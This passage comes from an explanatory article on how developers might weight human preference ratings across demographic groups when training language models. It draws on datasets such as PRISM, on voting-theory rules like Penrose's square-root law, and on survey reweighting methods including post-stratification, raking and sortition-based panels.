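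In a second experiment, the researchers tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the US sample, let each panel select the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 men tended to choose worse models for the population than representative panels did. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but left non-white participants worse off. An overall average would have hidden that harm, as it did in the simulated groups of Chakraborty and colleagues.

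The same experiment suggests how much people disagree regardless of the mix of groups. Participants saw up to four models at a time, and even the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice. No weighting of the feedback could have found a model among the 21 that most American participants would pick.

Part of the disagreement comes from the subject of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues tested whether personal attributes predicted the topics people raised, after accounting for the type of conversation. About 11% of the relationships were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and participants outside the US asked less about abortion. But in 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random draw would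 be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Participants who had asked the same thing still rated the answers differently.

### Differences within and between countries

The best evidence on how countries differ comes from a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside their dataset. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, with samples matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a shared pool of 60, such as a request for productivity tips or for help in talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers. One answer was a model's default. For most prompts, the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular or security to self-expression.

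In each of the five countries, people were spread widely across both scales, with the largest number near the middle, and the national distributions looked similar. By the formula above, giving France and India equal weight would therefore barely change the pooled result on these prompts, and people within each country would still disagree widely.

This result may not extend to other subjects. The two scales come from the World Values Survey, where they do separate countries, but its questions are about God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries in their study looked similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Country weights could therefore matter a lot for answers about religion but hardly at all for travel advice.

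Earlier research relied on opinion surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) and the paper that introduced the GlobalOpinionQA dataset (Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers. Zhang and colleagues object that such surveys contain no questions about chatbot answers, and that a model's survey answers often don't match what it writes in ordinary use.

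They instead gave their everyday prompts to 21 models current in early 2025 and had an AI judge place the answers on the two scales. In English, almost all the answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved to the traditional side. Newer models may behave differently. The study examined the models' answers, not their training data, so it doesn't establish that skewed rater pools caused the lean.

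### Ways of drawing the groups

All of these comparisons depend on how the researcher defines the groups. The most common method is to ask raters about themselves. PRISM let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, which produced 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. To compare groups, the researchers sorted these into a few categories using GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled people who had written "american" as white, and then checked every label by hand. Another 86 people preferred not to state their ethnicity. A developer who weights by ethnicity has to assign these raters a weight they did not choose, which is zero if they are left out.

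Declared traits can also be combined, which makes groups very small. With six age bands, three genders, eight ethnic categories and ten regions, there are 1,440 possible groups for PRISM's 1,500 participants, or about one person per group. Researchers therefore usually balance one trait at a time, as *Democratic Preference Alignment* did when it trained models on PRISM with weights matched to the US population. This can leave some combinations out entirely. For example, a pool of 50 young women and 50 old men is balanced by age and by gender but has no young men or old women.

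Grouping raters by country or region takes only one piece of information per rater, which platforms often already have, but it is the method most likely to mislabel people. In PRISM, 94% of the participants from the Middle East are from Israel, and everyone in the category for Northern America outside the US is Canadian. A developer who raised the weight of "the Middle East" would mostly be raising the weight of Israelis. Crowdworkers are also unusual within their own countries. Kirk and colleagues point out that their crowdworkers were all active internet users who knew enough English for the task and chose to take part for the money. And a single figure for a country leaves out most of the disagreement within it, as the YouGov survey showed.

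The third method sorts raters by how they rate rather than by who they are, so no one has to declare anything. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this with a technique called the spectral meta-learner. Several raters judge the same pairs, and each pick becomes $+1$ for the first option or $-1$ for the second. The method then calculates the covariance between every two raters' picks, which is positive if they tend to pick alike and negative if they tend to pick opposites. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each rater a single number that best accounts for this pattern. If a minority consistently wants the opposite of what the majority wants, its members get numbers of the opposite sign.

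The researchers tested this on small crowds of simulated raters who judged the movements of simulated robots, and could pick out a minority with a different goal. They present it as a proof of concept. The method multiplies each choice by its rater's number and adds up the results, so a rater with a negative number counts in favour of the option they rejected. This makes sense for the malicious or confused raters the technique was designed to handle, but for South it would be worse than a majority vote. To protect small groups, a developer would have to stop after finding the clusters and either train on each one separately or give the clusters their own weights.

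Clustering raters by preference also gives a developer different information from grouping them by demographics. If a developer sorted the 1,000 people in the running example by their pick between A and B, 640 would be in the A cluster and 360 in the B cluster. Everyone within a cluster would agree, but three-quarters of the people who prefer B are from North, so neither cluster would represent South, and the developer could not tell whether the model served South badly. The B cluster's share of the population is also unknown, because no census records how many people in a country prefer B. If the rater pool is skewed, the cluster sizes will be too.

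The method needs rater identifiers and several judgements of the same pair of answers. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include both. Community Alignment does, but PRISM has identifiers and few cases where participants rated the same answers.

### The privacy of demographic labels

Weighting by declared traits requires recording them, and ethnicity and religion are among the most harmful traits to leak. Preference data adds to the risk because it also records what people talked about, which in PRISM includes abortion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with identifiers, searched the text for personal details and forbade users of the dataset to identify anyone. Participants had 14 days to withdraw, and the researchers promise to act on later removal requests within 30 days of confirming the requester's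 identity. They say a risk of identification remains. Removing someone's data from the official version also does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

Participants from the smallest groups are the easiest to identify. PRISM has only one participant from Oceania outside Australia and New Zealand, so region alone singles that person out. Participants from small ethnic groups or thinly sampled regions can also become unique, or nearly unique, when someone combines age, gender, ethnicity and region. Finer categories would reveal neglected intersections but also make their members easier to find. People with good reason to fear exposure may also choose "Prefer not to say", which would leave the most missing labels in the group that most needs a correction.

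A developer could calculate each rater's weight once, store it with the comparisons and delete the rater's traits. This would reduce the harm from a leak, although an unusually high weight could still reveal that a rater belongs to a rare group. Deleting the traits would also make the choice of groups permanent. If someone later suspected that the model served older women badly, the developer could not check or reweight older women's ratings.

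## Should each person count equally, or each group?

A developer who wants to correct the weights has to decide what they should be. Political philosophers and voting theorists have debated similar questions for decades, mostly about elections and about councils whose members represent populations of very different sizes. There are five main options. The simplest two give every person the same weight, or every group the same weight. Degressive proportionality is a compromise between them that gives a larger group more weight in total but less per member. The other two set weights by how much people use the product or how much is at stake for them.

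The table applies each rule to North and South, assuming that people in North use the model twice as much as people in South, and that people in South have five times as much at stake. Degressive proportionality here uses the square root of group size. The approval figures are for a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equally often.

| Rule | South's weight | One South rater counts as | Pooled preference for A | North's approval | South's approval |
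|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | 5% | 0.5 North raters | 67% | 70.0% | 10.1% |
| Equal per person | 10% | 1 North rater | 64% | 69.9% | 10.3% |
| Square root of group size | 25% | 3 North raters | 55% | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| By stakes | 36% | 5 North raters | 49% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Equal per group | 50% | 9 North raters | 40% | 30.7% | 88.6% |

The result reverses at a South weight of one third, where $0.7 - 0.6w = 0.5$. At that weight, each South rater counts 4.5 times as much as a North rater. Moving from equal weight per person to equal weight per group raises South's approval by 78 points and lowers North's by 39. Because North has nine times as many people, about 78 more people approve in South and about 353 fewer in North.

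### Equal weight for each person

The case for counting each person equally starts from the equal worth of all human beings. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* quotes the political theorist Robert Dahl on this point, and notes that theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. Voting theory formalizes the rule as anonymity. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) defines anonymity as the requirement that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots, which rules out giving any voter extra weight.

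Counting each person equally means giving equal weight to everyone in the target population, which can require weighting raters unequally. If South made up 30% of the target population but still only 10% of the raters, it would get 30% of the total weight. Each South rater would then count about 3.9 times as much as a North rater, and the pooled preference for A would be 52%.

Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI training at all, since some raters have more experience and others take their opinions from someone else. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) reject extra votes for expertise when people's interests conflict. They argue that knowing more about a subject doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, and that experts can use their knowledge to persuade voters instead. Raters usually work alone,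 so an expert rater has nobody to persuade. Extra weight for doctors makes sense when the question is whether a medical answer is accurate, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that it may be acceptable when people differ only in what they know. But a doctor has no better claim than a patient to decide how bluntly a model should deliver bad news.

A more serious objection is that equal weights ignore how much a decision matters to each person. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are fair in general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Where stakes differ greatly, they argue, equal votes are disrespectful to people who have to submit to a majority that hardly cares. A defender of equal weights can answer that in AI training the developer would have to estimate the stakes, which would give it more room to favour some groups over others than equal weights do.

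### Equal weight for each group

Some federations give their members equal weight because the members joined as separate political communities. Every US state has two senators, although California has about 70 times as many people as Wyoming. A similar argument can apply to AI models. Suppose North and South are language communities with different customs for writing a letter of condolence. North's custom isn't more correct just because nine times as many people follow it.

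For questions with a correct answer, there is also a statistical argument for weighting groups more equally. If the raters in a group share a source of error, such as the same misleading textbook, 900 of them provide much less information than 900 independent people would. Suppose a tenth of the variance in raters' errors comes from an error that their whole group shares. The variance of the average of $n$ raters is then proportional to $0.1 + 0.9/n$, which is 0.101 for North and 0.109 for South. The most precise estimate weights each group by the inverse of its variance, so South gets 48%. This argument doesn't apply to preferences, because if 900 people want A for the same reason, all 900 would still be better off with A.

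An obvious objection to weighting groups equally is that one person in South then counts as much as nine people in North, even though individuals rather than groups read the answers. A defender can reply that North has other influence over the model, since a company already has a commercial reason to please its largest group of customers. That reply is weaker when a government or charity provides the model.

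Equal group weights also depend on how someone draws the groups. Suppose a developer divides North into two groups of 450 with the same views as before. There are now three groups, each with a weight of one third, and the pooled preference for A is

$$\frac{0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1}{3} = 0.5.$$

A now ties instead of losing 40% to 60%, though nobody has changed their mind. Dividing North into three groups would make A the winner with 55%. Dividing South into two and leaving North whole would reduce A to 30%.

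This splitting problem affects every rule that gives smaller groups more weight per person. Suppose a group of $n$ people gets a weight proportional to $n^\alpha$. If it splits into $k$ equal parts, their combined weight is proportional to

$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha} = k^{1-\alpha}\,n^{\alpha}.$$

The extra factor $k^{1-\alpha}$ disappears only when $\alpha = 1$, which gives each person equal weight. With square-root weights ($\alpha = 1/2$), splitting North in two raises the pooled preference for A from 55% to 59%.

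When each group counts equally, a side can gain influence by having more groups. Every state has the same number of votes in the U.S. Senate, regardless of population. For decades before the American Civil War, new states entered the union in pairs, one slave state and one free state, to keep the Senate balanced even though the free states had far more people. Internet votes have the same problem with individuals, who can vote from several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues discuss a requirement called false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by doing this.

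Splitting can also happen by accident. The PRISM dataset counts the UK separately from the rest of Europe, so weighting its regions equally would give Europe two shares. A developer can guard against deliberate manipulation by choosing groups that someone else defined for another purpose, such as countries, and fixing them before looking at the ratings. The weights will still depend on where the borders happen to lie.

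### Degressive proportionality and the square-root rule

The European Parliament distributes its 720 seats by degressive proportionality, which gives larger countries more seats but fewer per person. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, works similarly. Bremen has three seats for 663,000 people and North Rhine-Westphalia has six for about 18 million, so one person in Bremen counts as much as about 14 in North Rhine-Westphalia. Supporters argue that this stops the largest members from dominating and reassures small ones, whose interests may differ, while still taking population into account. It is difficult to choose how much extra weight small members should get. In the European Parliament, governments negotiate the numbers.

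Lionel Penrose proposed the best-known formula in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly (*Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*). He wanted to give every citizen equal influence. According to *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), he objected that weights proportional to population overlook the basic statistics of majority voting.

Penrose's argument assumes two stages. People vote within their group, and a delegate then casts the group's whole weight for whichever option won. Consider a group of $N = 2m+1$ people. As *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains, one person's vote changes the group's decision only if the other $2m$ people split evenly. If they vote independently and are equally likely to choose either option, the probability of an even split is

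$$\binom{2m}{m}\frac{1}{2^{2m}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi m}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}.$$

The chance of being decisive is about 8% in a group of 100 and 2.7% in a group of 900, so a person in the larger group has a third of the chance, even though the group is nine times as large.

The group's weight $w$ must also decide the final vote. With many groups and no dominant one, the probability that it does is roughly proportional to $w$. Each person's influence is the product of the two probabilities, so it is proportional to $w/\sqrt{N}$, which is equal across groups when $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. Since $\sqrt{900} = 30$ and $\sqrt{100} = 10$, South gets 10/40, or 25%, of the total weight.

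Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* that the approximation for $w$ is accurate to within 10% for the US Electoral College. The approximation can fail when there are few groups. In their example, four groups have weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2, and the last group can never affect the result. With only two groups, North would win every disagreement in Penrose's council unless South had at least as much weight.

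The assumption that people vote independently is a bigger problem. Independent votes largely cancel out in a big group, leaving an average gap between the two sides of about $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$, as *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) derives from the central limit theorem. That is 24 votes in North and 8 in South. The gaps in the example are 360 and 80, far too large for independent coin flips.

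Kirsch, in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, drops the assumption of independence within groups but keeps it between them. He proves that the council's result comes closest to a direct vote of the whole population when each group's weight is proportional to its expected gap, because this is the net number of people whom the delegate represents. On the A–B question, weights of 360 for North and 80 for South give A a lead of 280, the same as its lead in a direct vote (640 to 360).

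If people vote independently, this again gives the square root. Now suppose a religion, a tradition or a television channel influences everyone in the group, so that each person votes yes with probability $(1+Z)/2$, where $Z$ lies between −1 and 1 and changes from question to question. The gap is then close to $N|Z|$. If $|Z|$ has the same average in every group, the fair weight is proportional to $N$, so Penrose's own aim leads to equal weight per person. Kirsch shows that intermediate rules are possible if shared beliefs are weaker in larger groups.

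Election results fit proportional weights much better than square-root weights. If voters were independent, the percentage gap between two candidates would shrink in proportion to $N^{-0.5}$ as the number of voters, $N$, grows. Gelman and colleagues found that in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the gap within states shrank in proportion to $N^{-0.16}$. The exponents for other US elections and for European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. When they removed national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts at random between states, the exponent became −0.494, which suggests that shared swings explain most of the difference. They conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair". Their data suggest that a voter's chance of casting a decisive vote is proportional to about $N^{-0.9}$, which would give South 12%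 instead of the 25% it gets with square-root weights.

Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach a similar result when the decision is a point on a scale instead of a choice between two options. Square-root weights are fair if everyone's preferences are independent and follow the same distribution, but polarisation between groups quickly makes proportional weights fairer. Poland nevertheless lobbied for the square-root rule in the EU's Council of Ministers in 2007, as Maaser and Napel report in another paper.

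A more basic difference from Penrose's council is that nobody casts a group's weight as a block in reward model training. North's weight is split 70% for A and 30% for B instead of all going to A. If one rater changes their pick, the pooled preference changes by $w_g/N_g$, the group's weight divided by its number of raters. Giving each rater equal influence therefore requires weights proportional to $N_g$, whether or not people vote independently. Penrose's argument could apply if the developer took a majority vote within each of many groups and trained on the results. Otherwise, square-root weighting is one compromise among many, and it gives each South rater three times the influence of a North rater.

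### Weight by use

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists four kinds of people whose values a system could follow: its direct users, the wider population, vulnerable groups and policymakers. The argument for weighting people by how much they use the model is that someone who reads 200 answers a month has more to gain from good ones than someone who reads two, and that developers already have usage records. If each person in North uses the model twice as much as each person in South, South's weight is $100/1{,}900$, or 5.3%.

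The main problem with weighting by use is that a group that gets poor answers will use the model less, which reduces its weight and can make the answers even worse. If people in South halved their use, their weight would drop to 2.7%. The rule also ignores people who cannot afford the model and people who are affected by the model but don't use it, such as job applicants screened with it. A developer could estimate how much each group would use a model that served it well, but that would be largely guesswork. Weighting by use seems most defensible for matters such as formatting, where non-users have little at stake.

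### Weight by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests, and strong feelings alone don't increase it. They argue that this shows people more respect than equal votes do when stakes differ. It also gives people more control over their own lives, because they have the most say in what affects them most.

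Their third argument is a theorem. Suppose everyone votes for whichever of two options is better for them, with a weight equal to how much better it is. The total weight behind each option is then the total benefit to the people who vote for it, so the winning option brings the greater total benefit. The theorem also holds if benefits to badly off people count for more, as long as the weights include that adjustment.

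In the running example, suppose the choice matters $k$ times as much to each person in South as to each person in North. B wins the weighted vote when

$$270 + 90k > 630 + 10k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > 4.5.$$

The turning point means that a developer who wants B to win because of the stakes needs evidence that South has more than 4.5 times as much at stake per person. Weighting the groups equally amounts to assuming that it has nine times as much.

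Comparisons alone cannot show how much raters have at stake, and raters who know that higher stakes give their ratings more weight have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing what they prefer. For instance, a developer can reasonably assume that answers about asylum claims matter more to refugees than to other users, but would still need refugees' ratings to find out which answers are better.

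They also concede that measuring stakes requires a theory of social justice, and that the weights have to be different for each pair of options, so a fixed weight for South would violate their principle. South might have a great deal at stake in answers about its religion and nothing special in answers about spreadsheets. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby agree that votes should have different weights but object to setting them this way. They defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy.

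### Minorities that lose every time

If North and South disagreed in the same way on every question, equal weight per person would make South a persistent minority that lost every time, even though each vote was fair. If people's preferences instead varied independently from one question to the next, each person would be on the winning side slightly more than half the time.

Whether this wrongs South is debatable. Losing a fair vote is not normally an injustice, and if B won instead, the 640 people who prefer A would lose to the 360 who prefer B. But a vote is worth little to people if it never has a realistic chance of changing anything. South's complaint is strongest when a majority with little at stake imposes a great loss on a minority, the case Brighouse and Fleurbaey emphasise. It is weaker if people in South can easily switch to another model, though switching may not help much, since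 Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 models leaned the same way on questions of value.

Low turnout among people with little at stake can partly correct this problem in elections, but not in paid rating. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that a 40% minority with high stakes can win if enough of the less interested majority stay at home. In the running example, B would win if fewer than 22% of the people in North took part. But developers pay raters to judge whatever pairs they see, so people who hardly care about a question still answer it.

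Fixed weights don't prevent one group from always losing. If every question splits the groups in the same way, any South weight above one third makes North, with its 900 people, lose every time. For each group to win sometimes, the weights would have to vary with the question, or the policy would have to give each group's answer some of the time.

Adding a compromise answer may not help either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count, which pooled training approximates, tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. But suppose everyone ranks a compromise, D, between A and B. D beats A among the 36% who prefer B, and beats B among the 64% who prefer A, so it wins 50% of its comparisons on average, and A still comes first with 64%. Compromise is easier when the question is one of degree, such as how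 formal an answer should be. The forum post *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* recommends that parliaments settle some issues by averaging members' positions, so that every member has some influence.

For some harms, limiting the answers a model may give is more appropriate than weighting groups' feedback. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a model trained to maximise raters' approval is not necessarily just, because majority values can place serious burdens on minorities. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach a similar conclusion by considering who has a stake in a decision. For example, only the individual has a stake in what they believe, so nobody else should have a vote on it. A developer could apply this by ruling out answers that violate someone's basic rights before collecting comparisons.

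### Which population should a worldwide model represent?

All five rules need a target population. Halpern and colleagues define the preference probabilities that a reward model estimates as the chance that a random member of that population prefers one answer to another. For Conitzer and colleagues, the right population is everyone the system will affect, and they add that small children and animals may need someone to represent them. For a model with users in most countries, that population could include almost everyone alive.

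The choice between counting people equally and counting groups equally matters much more at this scale. India has roughly 68% of the combined population of the five countries in the Community Alignment dataset, so it would get that share of the weight if each person counted equally, 44% under the square-root rule and 20% if each country counted equally. Italy would get about 3%, 9% and 20% under the same three rules.

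Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers two ways to find principles for people who disagree. One is to look for values they already share, but he thinks it may be premature to speak of such a consensus about AI. The other is to ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which nobody knows their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and that AI would then have to benefit the world's worst-off people. His suggestion is about who should benefit, not whose ratings should count, but it is hard to reconcile with a target population of present users, which leaves out people too poor to use the model.

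Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that no election has ever included the whole world. Every electorate gives the people outside it a weight of zero, so choosing a target population also means choosing weights. They think the people who live in an area should make the decisions that affect only that area, while problems with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government. For AI, this would mean using different target populations for different prompts. French people's ratings could determine how a model explains French etiquette, and ratings from a global sample could determine how it responds to requests for help with a biological weapon.

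Another option is to build a separate model for each country from its own citizens' feedback. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who eat at different restaurants because they cannot agree on one. They warn that separate models could divide people unnecessarily, and that models with different goals might conflict. Separate national models would also leave minorities within each country as outnumbered as before.

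The developer usually makes this choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define appropriate behaviour for a global audience, and calls for regulation and public participation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats alignment as a governance problem that requires legitimate input from affected populations. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, known as a constitution. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that in practice a company's board may decide what goes into it, and suggests treating the decision as an election in which the candidates are values and the stakeholders' preferences determine the winners. Someone would first have to decide who the stakeholders are.

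## How is feedback reweighted to match a chosen population?

To match a chosen population, a developer divides each group's share of that population by its share of the ratings, then multiplies the loss on each of that group's ratings by the result. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) describes it as the simplest way to weight a survey.

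In the earlier case, South makes up 30% of the target population but only 10% of the raters. Each South rating therefore gets a weight of $0.3/0.1 = 3$ and each North rating a weight of $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$, which lowers the pooled preference for A from 64% to 52%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting policy that gives A half the time, the trained policy would give A 69% of the time instead of 99.7%. South's approval would rise from 10.3% to 34.8%, and North's would fall from 69.9% to 57.6%.

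The developer can copy ratings from the underrepresented group instead of multiplying losses. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers that detect offensive language. The match is approximate because each rating can only be entered a whole number of times. A South rating should count about 3.86 times as much as a North one, so the developer would enter each South rating four times. This would give South a group weight of 30.8%.

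Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters. Half of the raters were more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and half were less likely. The researchers deleted half of the ratings from the more sensitive type and trained a classifier on the rest. Its predictions of how many people would find each tweet offensive got worse. Duplicating the remaining ratings from the sensitive type almost fully reversed the decline. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question hardly differed between versions, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

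For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying helped only on tweets the annotators disagreed about. Conditions in the simulation also favoured the method, because the two types of rater differed by design and the researchers knew each rater's type.

### Raking

Post-stratification on several traits requires the population share of every combination of them. A developer may know how many people live in each region and how many are over 50, but not how many people over 50 live in each region. Raking needs only the separate totals. It scales the weights to match the totals for one trait, then scales them again for the next, and repeats the cycle until the weights match all the totals.

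Suppose 40% of the target population is over 50, but only 19% of the raters are (190 of 1,000). Of those 190 raters, 180 are in North and 10 are in South. The table shows each group's total weight at each step.

| Group | Raters | After matching region | After matching age | Final total | Each rater counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, 50 or under | 720 | 560 | 405 | 381 | 0.53 |
| North, over 50 | 180 | 140 | 329 | 319 | 1.77 |
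| South, 50 or under | 90 | 270 | 195 | 219 | 2.43 |
| South, over 50 | 10 | 30 | 71 | 81 | 8.13 |

Adjusting the weights to match the population by region gives the South its target of 30% of the total weight, but leaves older people with only 17%. Adjusting them by age then corrects older people's share but lowers the South's to 26.6%. Repeating both adjustments a few more times brings both shares to their targets.

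Raking preserves the association between region and age among the raters, so it doesn't correct the shares of groups defined by both. Older people in South get 8.1% of the weight even if they are 15% of the population. That weight is also split among only ten raters, so one careless rater among them distorts the feedback as much as 15 careless younger raters in North.

Developers can limit this by capping the weights, which introduces some bias but makes the result depend less on a few people. Barratt and colleagues give the example of keeping every weight between half and twice the uniform weight. If the developer weights by region alone and caps the weight on each of South's ratings at 2, South's group weight reaches only 20% and the pooled preference for A is 58%.

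### What weighting costs in precision

The usual measure of this dependence is the effective sample size, for which the statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey-weighting software, gives it in a form equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rating $i$. Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}} = n$, and any inequality lowers it. With South at 30%,

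$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.778^2 + 100 \times 3^2} \approx 692.$$

The 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 692 equally weighted ones. The equivalent number is 360 with equal group weights, 800 with square-root weights, 511 with the raked weights in the table, and 900 with the capped weights.

On a question that splits both groups evenly, the standard error of the pooled preference (the typical size of its chance error) is 1.6 percentage points without weights. It rises to 1.9 points with South at 30% and to 2.6 points with equal group weights. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, as *balance* (2023), another paper on weighting software, points out, but on the A–B question they are closely related. Because 90% of South agrees, a few South raters are enough to measure its preference well. The standard error on this question, calculated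 group by group, is 1.4 points both without weights and with South at 30%. The formula is therefore useful as a general warning but can overstate the loss of precision on a particular question.

Weighting by many traits at once can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) examines Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys with about 1,000 respondents each. After weighting by country, gender and age together, the average survey had an effective sample size of only 189. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduced it even more, despite having fewer categories, because the online surveys reached so few rural people.

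In simulations in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026), raking raised the effective sample size when the starting weights came from the survey design and lowered it when they came from a statistical model. A developer therefore has to calculate the effective sample size from the final weights.

Weighting also assumes that raters resemble the rest of their group. Suppose only 10% of South's raters prefer A, but 20% of South's whole population does. The correct pooled preference is then 55%, and the weighted estimate of 52% is 3 points too low. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a version of effective sample size that includes such errors. It is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error, which here is about 226 people. Collecting more ratings from the same sources would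 hardly help, because the bias of 3 points would remain. Even a million ratings would have an effective sample size of no more than 275.

### Democratic Preference Optimization

Sana, Wu and Wells tested population weights on language models in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, uses sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of a citizens' assembly so that the group resembles the public.

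The researchers first set quotas so that a panel would match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category could deviate by up to a tenth of its target, so a category with 20% of the population could fill between 18% and 22% of the panel. They set no quotas for "Other" or "Prefer not to say". They could choose from 1,394 of PRISM's participants, including those outside the US. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members.

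Many different panels could meet the quotas. A procedure called leximin sets the probability of drawing each one. It makes the lowest selection chance of any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Raters with the same traits get the same chance. If a panel of 100 had to include 70 people from North and 30 from South, each North rater would have a 7.8% chance of selection and each South rater a 30% chance. These chances are in the same proportion as the weights of 0.78 and 3, so with a single trait leximin reproduces post-stratification.

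The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons. For a panel $S$ with $k$ members, the objective is

$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i.$$

For the Soft Panel, they kept every rater and weighted each one by the probability $\pi_i$ of being selected:

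$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}.$$

The two objectives are equal on average. Rater $i$ contributes $L_i/k$ to the Hard Panel objective if selected and nothing otherwise, so the rater's expected contribution is $\pi_i L_i/k$. Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{hard}}(S)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

Every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the selection probabilities add up to $k$. Replacing $k$ with $\sum_i \pi_i$ turns the right-hand side into the Soft Panel objective.

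Sana and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B by DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They compared training on each of the two panels with training on all raters and on a subset that PRISM marks as representative of the US. They tested the models on 75 principles from a public consultation of about 1,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The score below is the average number of other models, out of four, that a model beat in a ranking.

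| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on all raters, the Hard Panel model won 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the Soft Panel model won 52.0% (50.6% to 53.4%). The five models ranked in the same order at one billion and three billion parameters, and the Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training grew with model size.

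### Why did the Hard Panel do better?

Better representation probably does not explain the Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel, because both represent the same population and have the same expected objective. The Soft Panel also uses ten times as many comparisons, so it should be less noisy and, if representation were all that mattered, should have done at least as well.

One possible cause is repetition. The researchers trained every model for 3,538 steps, which is two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the Hard Panel's comparisons. The ranking in the table follows the number of passes. They started from a model with no chatbot training, so extra passes over a small set of conversations may have taught it to answer better in general, regardless of who the raters were.

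Sana and colleagues partly checked for this. Training on the smaller datasets had changed the models' parameters more, so they retrained the Hard Panel and US subset models with fewer steps to make the changes about as large as with the full dataset. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US subset shrank only from 0.341 to 0.315. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due simply to the Hard Panel model moving further from the starting model. But even with 2,200 steps, the Hard Panel model was trained on each of its comparisons about 12 times.

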